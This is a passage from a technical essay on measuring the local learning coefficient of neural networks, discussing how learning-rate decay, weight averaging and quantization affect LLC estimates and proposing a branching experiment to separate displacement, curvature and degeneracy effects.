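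They tested this on a language model with 16.3 billion parameters, of which 1.4 billion are active for any one token. After 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, they trained two branches for another 400 billion tokens each, one with a decay and one without, and averaged checkpoints from the constant branch. The averaged model scored 63.95 on benchmarks overall, against 62.67 for the decayed model. Earlier in training, averaged models closely matched real decay runs.

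Weight averaging and learning rate decay don't end at exactly the same point. The averaged model had a loss of 0.697, compared with 0.675 for the decayed one. If the whole gap were excess loss, it would lower the LLC estimate by only 0.7 at t = 30 but by about 100 at t = 4,600. Tian and colleagues also plotted one layer's weights in two dimensions and saw the weights move toward the averaged ones during decay. This suggests that the two end up close together, but the plotting method (t-SNE) distorts distances.

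Averaging works best if the checkpoints are far enough apart to be independent. At a learning rate of 0.1, the position along a direction with a curvature of 0.033 stays correlated for about 300 steps. But if the checkpoints are so far apart that the valley floor bends between them, their average can end up on the valley wall, where the loss is higher.

### Compressibility as an independent check

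Another approach is to compare the LLC estimate with a measure that doesn't use the sampler. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values. A more degenerate network should tolerate coarser rounding. In theory, the number of bits needed per weight is roughly

(λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights and ε is the increase in loss one is willing to accept.

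The study used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each checkpoint, the researchers found the smallest number of rounding intervals that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. They estimated the LLC with t = 30 and γ = 300. In every model, the number of intervals and the estimated LLC had a nearly linear relationship over a range of checkpoints, with an R² of at least 0.98. The fits exclude checkpoints outside that range.

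Other ways of damaging the network gave weaker agreement. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with smaller factors, networks with higher LLC estimates were mostly harder to compress, but the trend flattened for the largest model late in training. Adding noise proportional to each weight had the expected effect, but the results for noise of a fixed size were more complicated. The curves for removing attention heads were too irregular to use.

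The high R² is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities usually rise during training, and any other quantity that rose smoothly over the same checkpoints would also correlate well. The researchers note that plotting the rounding threshold against the training step gives similar curves. The theory also doesn't predict the measured values. The LLC estimates were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, which would imply that each weight needs almost no bits. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, but the plots show the number of intervals, whose logarithm is the number of bits.

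Quantization can help separate the checkpoint's position from the landscape because rounding moves some weights uphill and others downhill, so the effect of a slope cancels on average. In a quadratic valley, the expected increase in loss depends on the curvature and the size of the rounding errors, but not on the checkpoint's displacement. If the LLC estimate rises during decay and the rounding threshold stays the same, displacement is a likely cause. If both rise, curvature or degeneracy has probably changed, but quantization can't be used to determine which. The Pythia study didn't test this approach, since it compared checkpoints within ordinary training runs and did not vary the learning rate.

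### Does moving the checkpoint change the solution?

Decay branches and averaging both assume that the network at the bottom of the valley is the same solution as the one on the wall, but there are reasons to doubt this. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that learning-rate decay makes models perform worse after quantization. In a test with a 160-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged checkpoints from a constant-rate run matched or beat decayed ones at 3 bits per weight. If decay only moved the weights to the bottom of the same valley, it shouldn't make them more sensitive to quantization. The obvious explanation is that curvature rises during the decay.

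*Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) also cites recent evidence that learning rate decay affects how well a model transfers to later stages of training. Such changes can happen within the same valley, since in the toy language of Wen and colleagues, moving down the wall alone can alter a model's predictions. But they mean that a corrected estimate may describe a network that the original run had not yet produced.

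The weights move fairly little during decay. Belloni and colleagues found that weight updates were much smaller in the decay phase than in the stable phase, in both a language model and an image classifier. A small movement can still change the degeneracy, because the LLC can change wherever a direction becomes flat or stops being flat.

The best response to the objection is to use methods that fail in different ways. A sweep over t doesn't move the weights, averaging moves them without training, and a decay branch trains them further. If all three give the same corrected value, the correction itself probably didn't create the result. If only the decay branch differs, the decay has probably changed the landscape around the weights.

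### A branching test

The experiment proposed below would separate the explanations more directly. Topollai and Choromanska trained suitable branches, as did Tian and colleagues, but both groups measured losses and benchmark scores instead of the LLC.

One test is to save the weights and optimizer state of a language model in the stable phase, then train two copies on the same minibatches in the same order. One copy keeps the peak learning rate, while the other's learning rate decays linearly to zero. Both should train for at least 3,000 steps, which was long enough in the runs of Liu and colleagues. The test should be repeated with several data orders.

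The next step is to estimate the LLC of both copies at three sampler settings: t = 30 with γ = 1, t = 300 with γ = 10, and t = 300 with γ = 1. At the higher t, dividing the sampler's step size by ten and using minibatches ten times as large keeps its numerical errors about the same. The last setting also needs chains about twice as long, because shallow directions settle more slowly under the weaker pull. Measuring the reference loss on a large fixed set of text helps limit its error, which t multiplies.

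The table gives the predicted difference between the copies (decayed minus constant) under three hypotheses. The displacement row assumes that decay removes 0.06 of excess loss from steep directions, about what the GPT-2 results suggest. The degeneracy row assumes that 40 flat directions become steep. The curvature row uses the earlier example of 1,000 directions whose curvature triples from 0.033 to 0.1.

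| What the decay changes | t = 30, γ = 1 | t = 300, γ = 10 | t = 300, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement only | +1.8 | +18 | +18 |
| Degeneracy only | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Curvature only | +125 | +125 | +29 |

The sizes are only illustrative, but the three causes produce different patterns. Displacement makes the difference grow tenfold with t, curvature makes it shrink when the pull weakens, and a change in degeneracy leaves it the same throughout. A single measurement at t = 300 and γ = 1 could not distinguish them. If several causes are present at once, their effects add, and one can estimate each from how the difference varies across the settings.

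The displacement hypothesis also predicts, with no free parameters, that the difference should grow by about t times the gap in loss between the two copies, which one can measure directly. The match won't be exact, because the copy at the peak rate moves further along the valley floor and so closes part of the gap. If only displacement in steep directions has changed, the variance estimator should show almost no difference between the copies.

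A third branch would test whether the change is permanent by returning the decayed copy to the peak learning rate and training it for a few thousand more steps alongside the constant copy. If the decay only moved the weights to the bottom of the same valley, the two estimates should soon agree again. A difference that remains after the losses have converged would be evidence that the decay led the network to a different solution.
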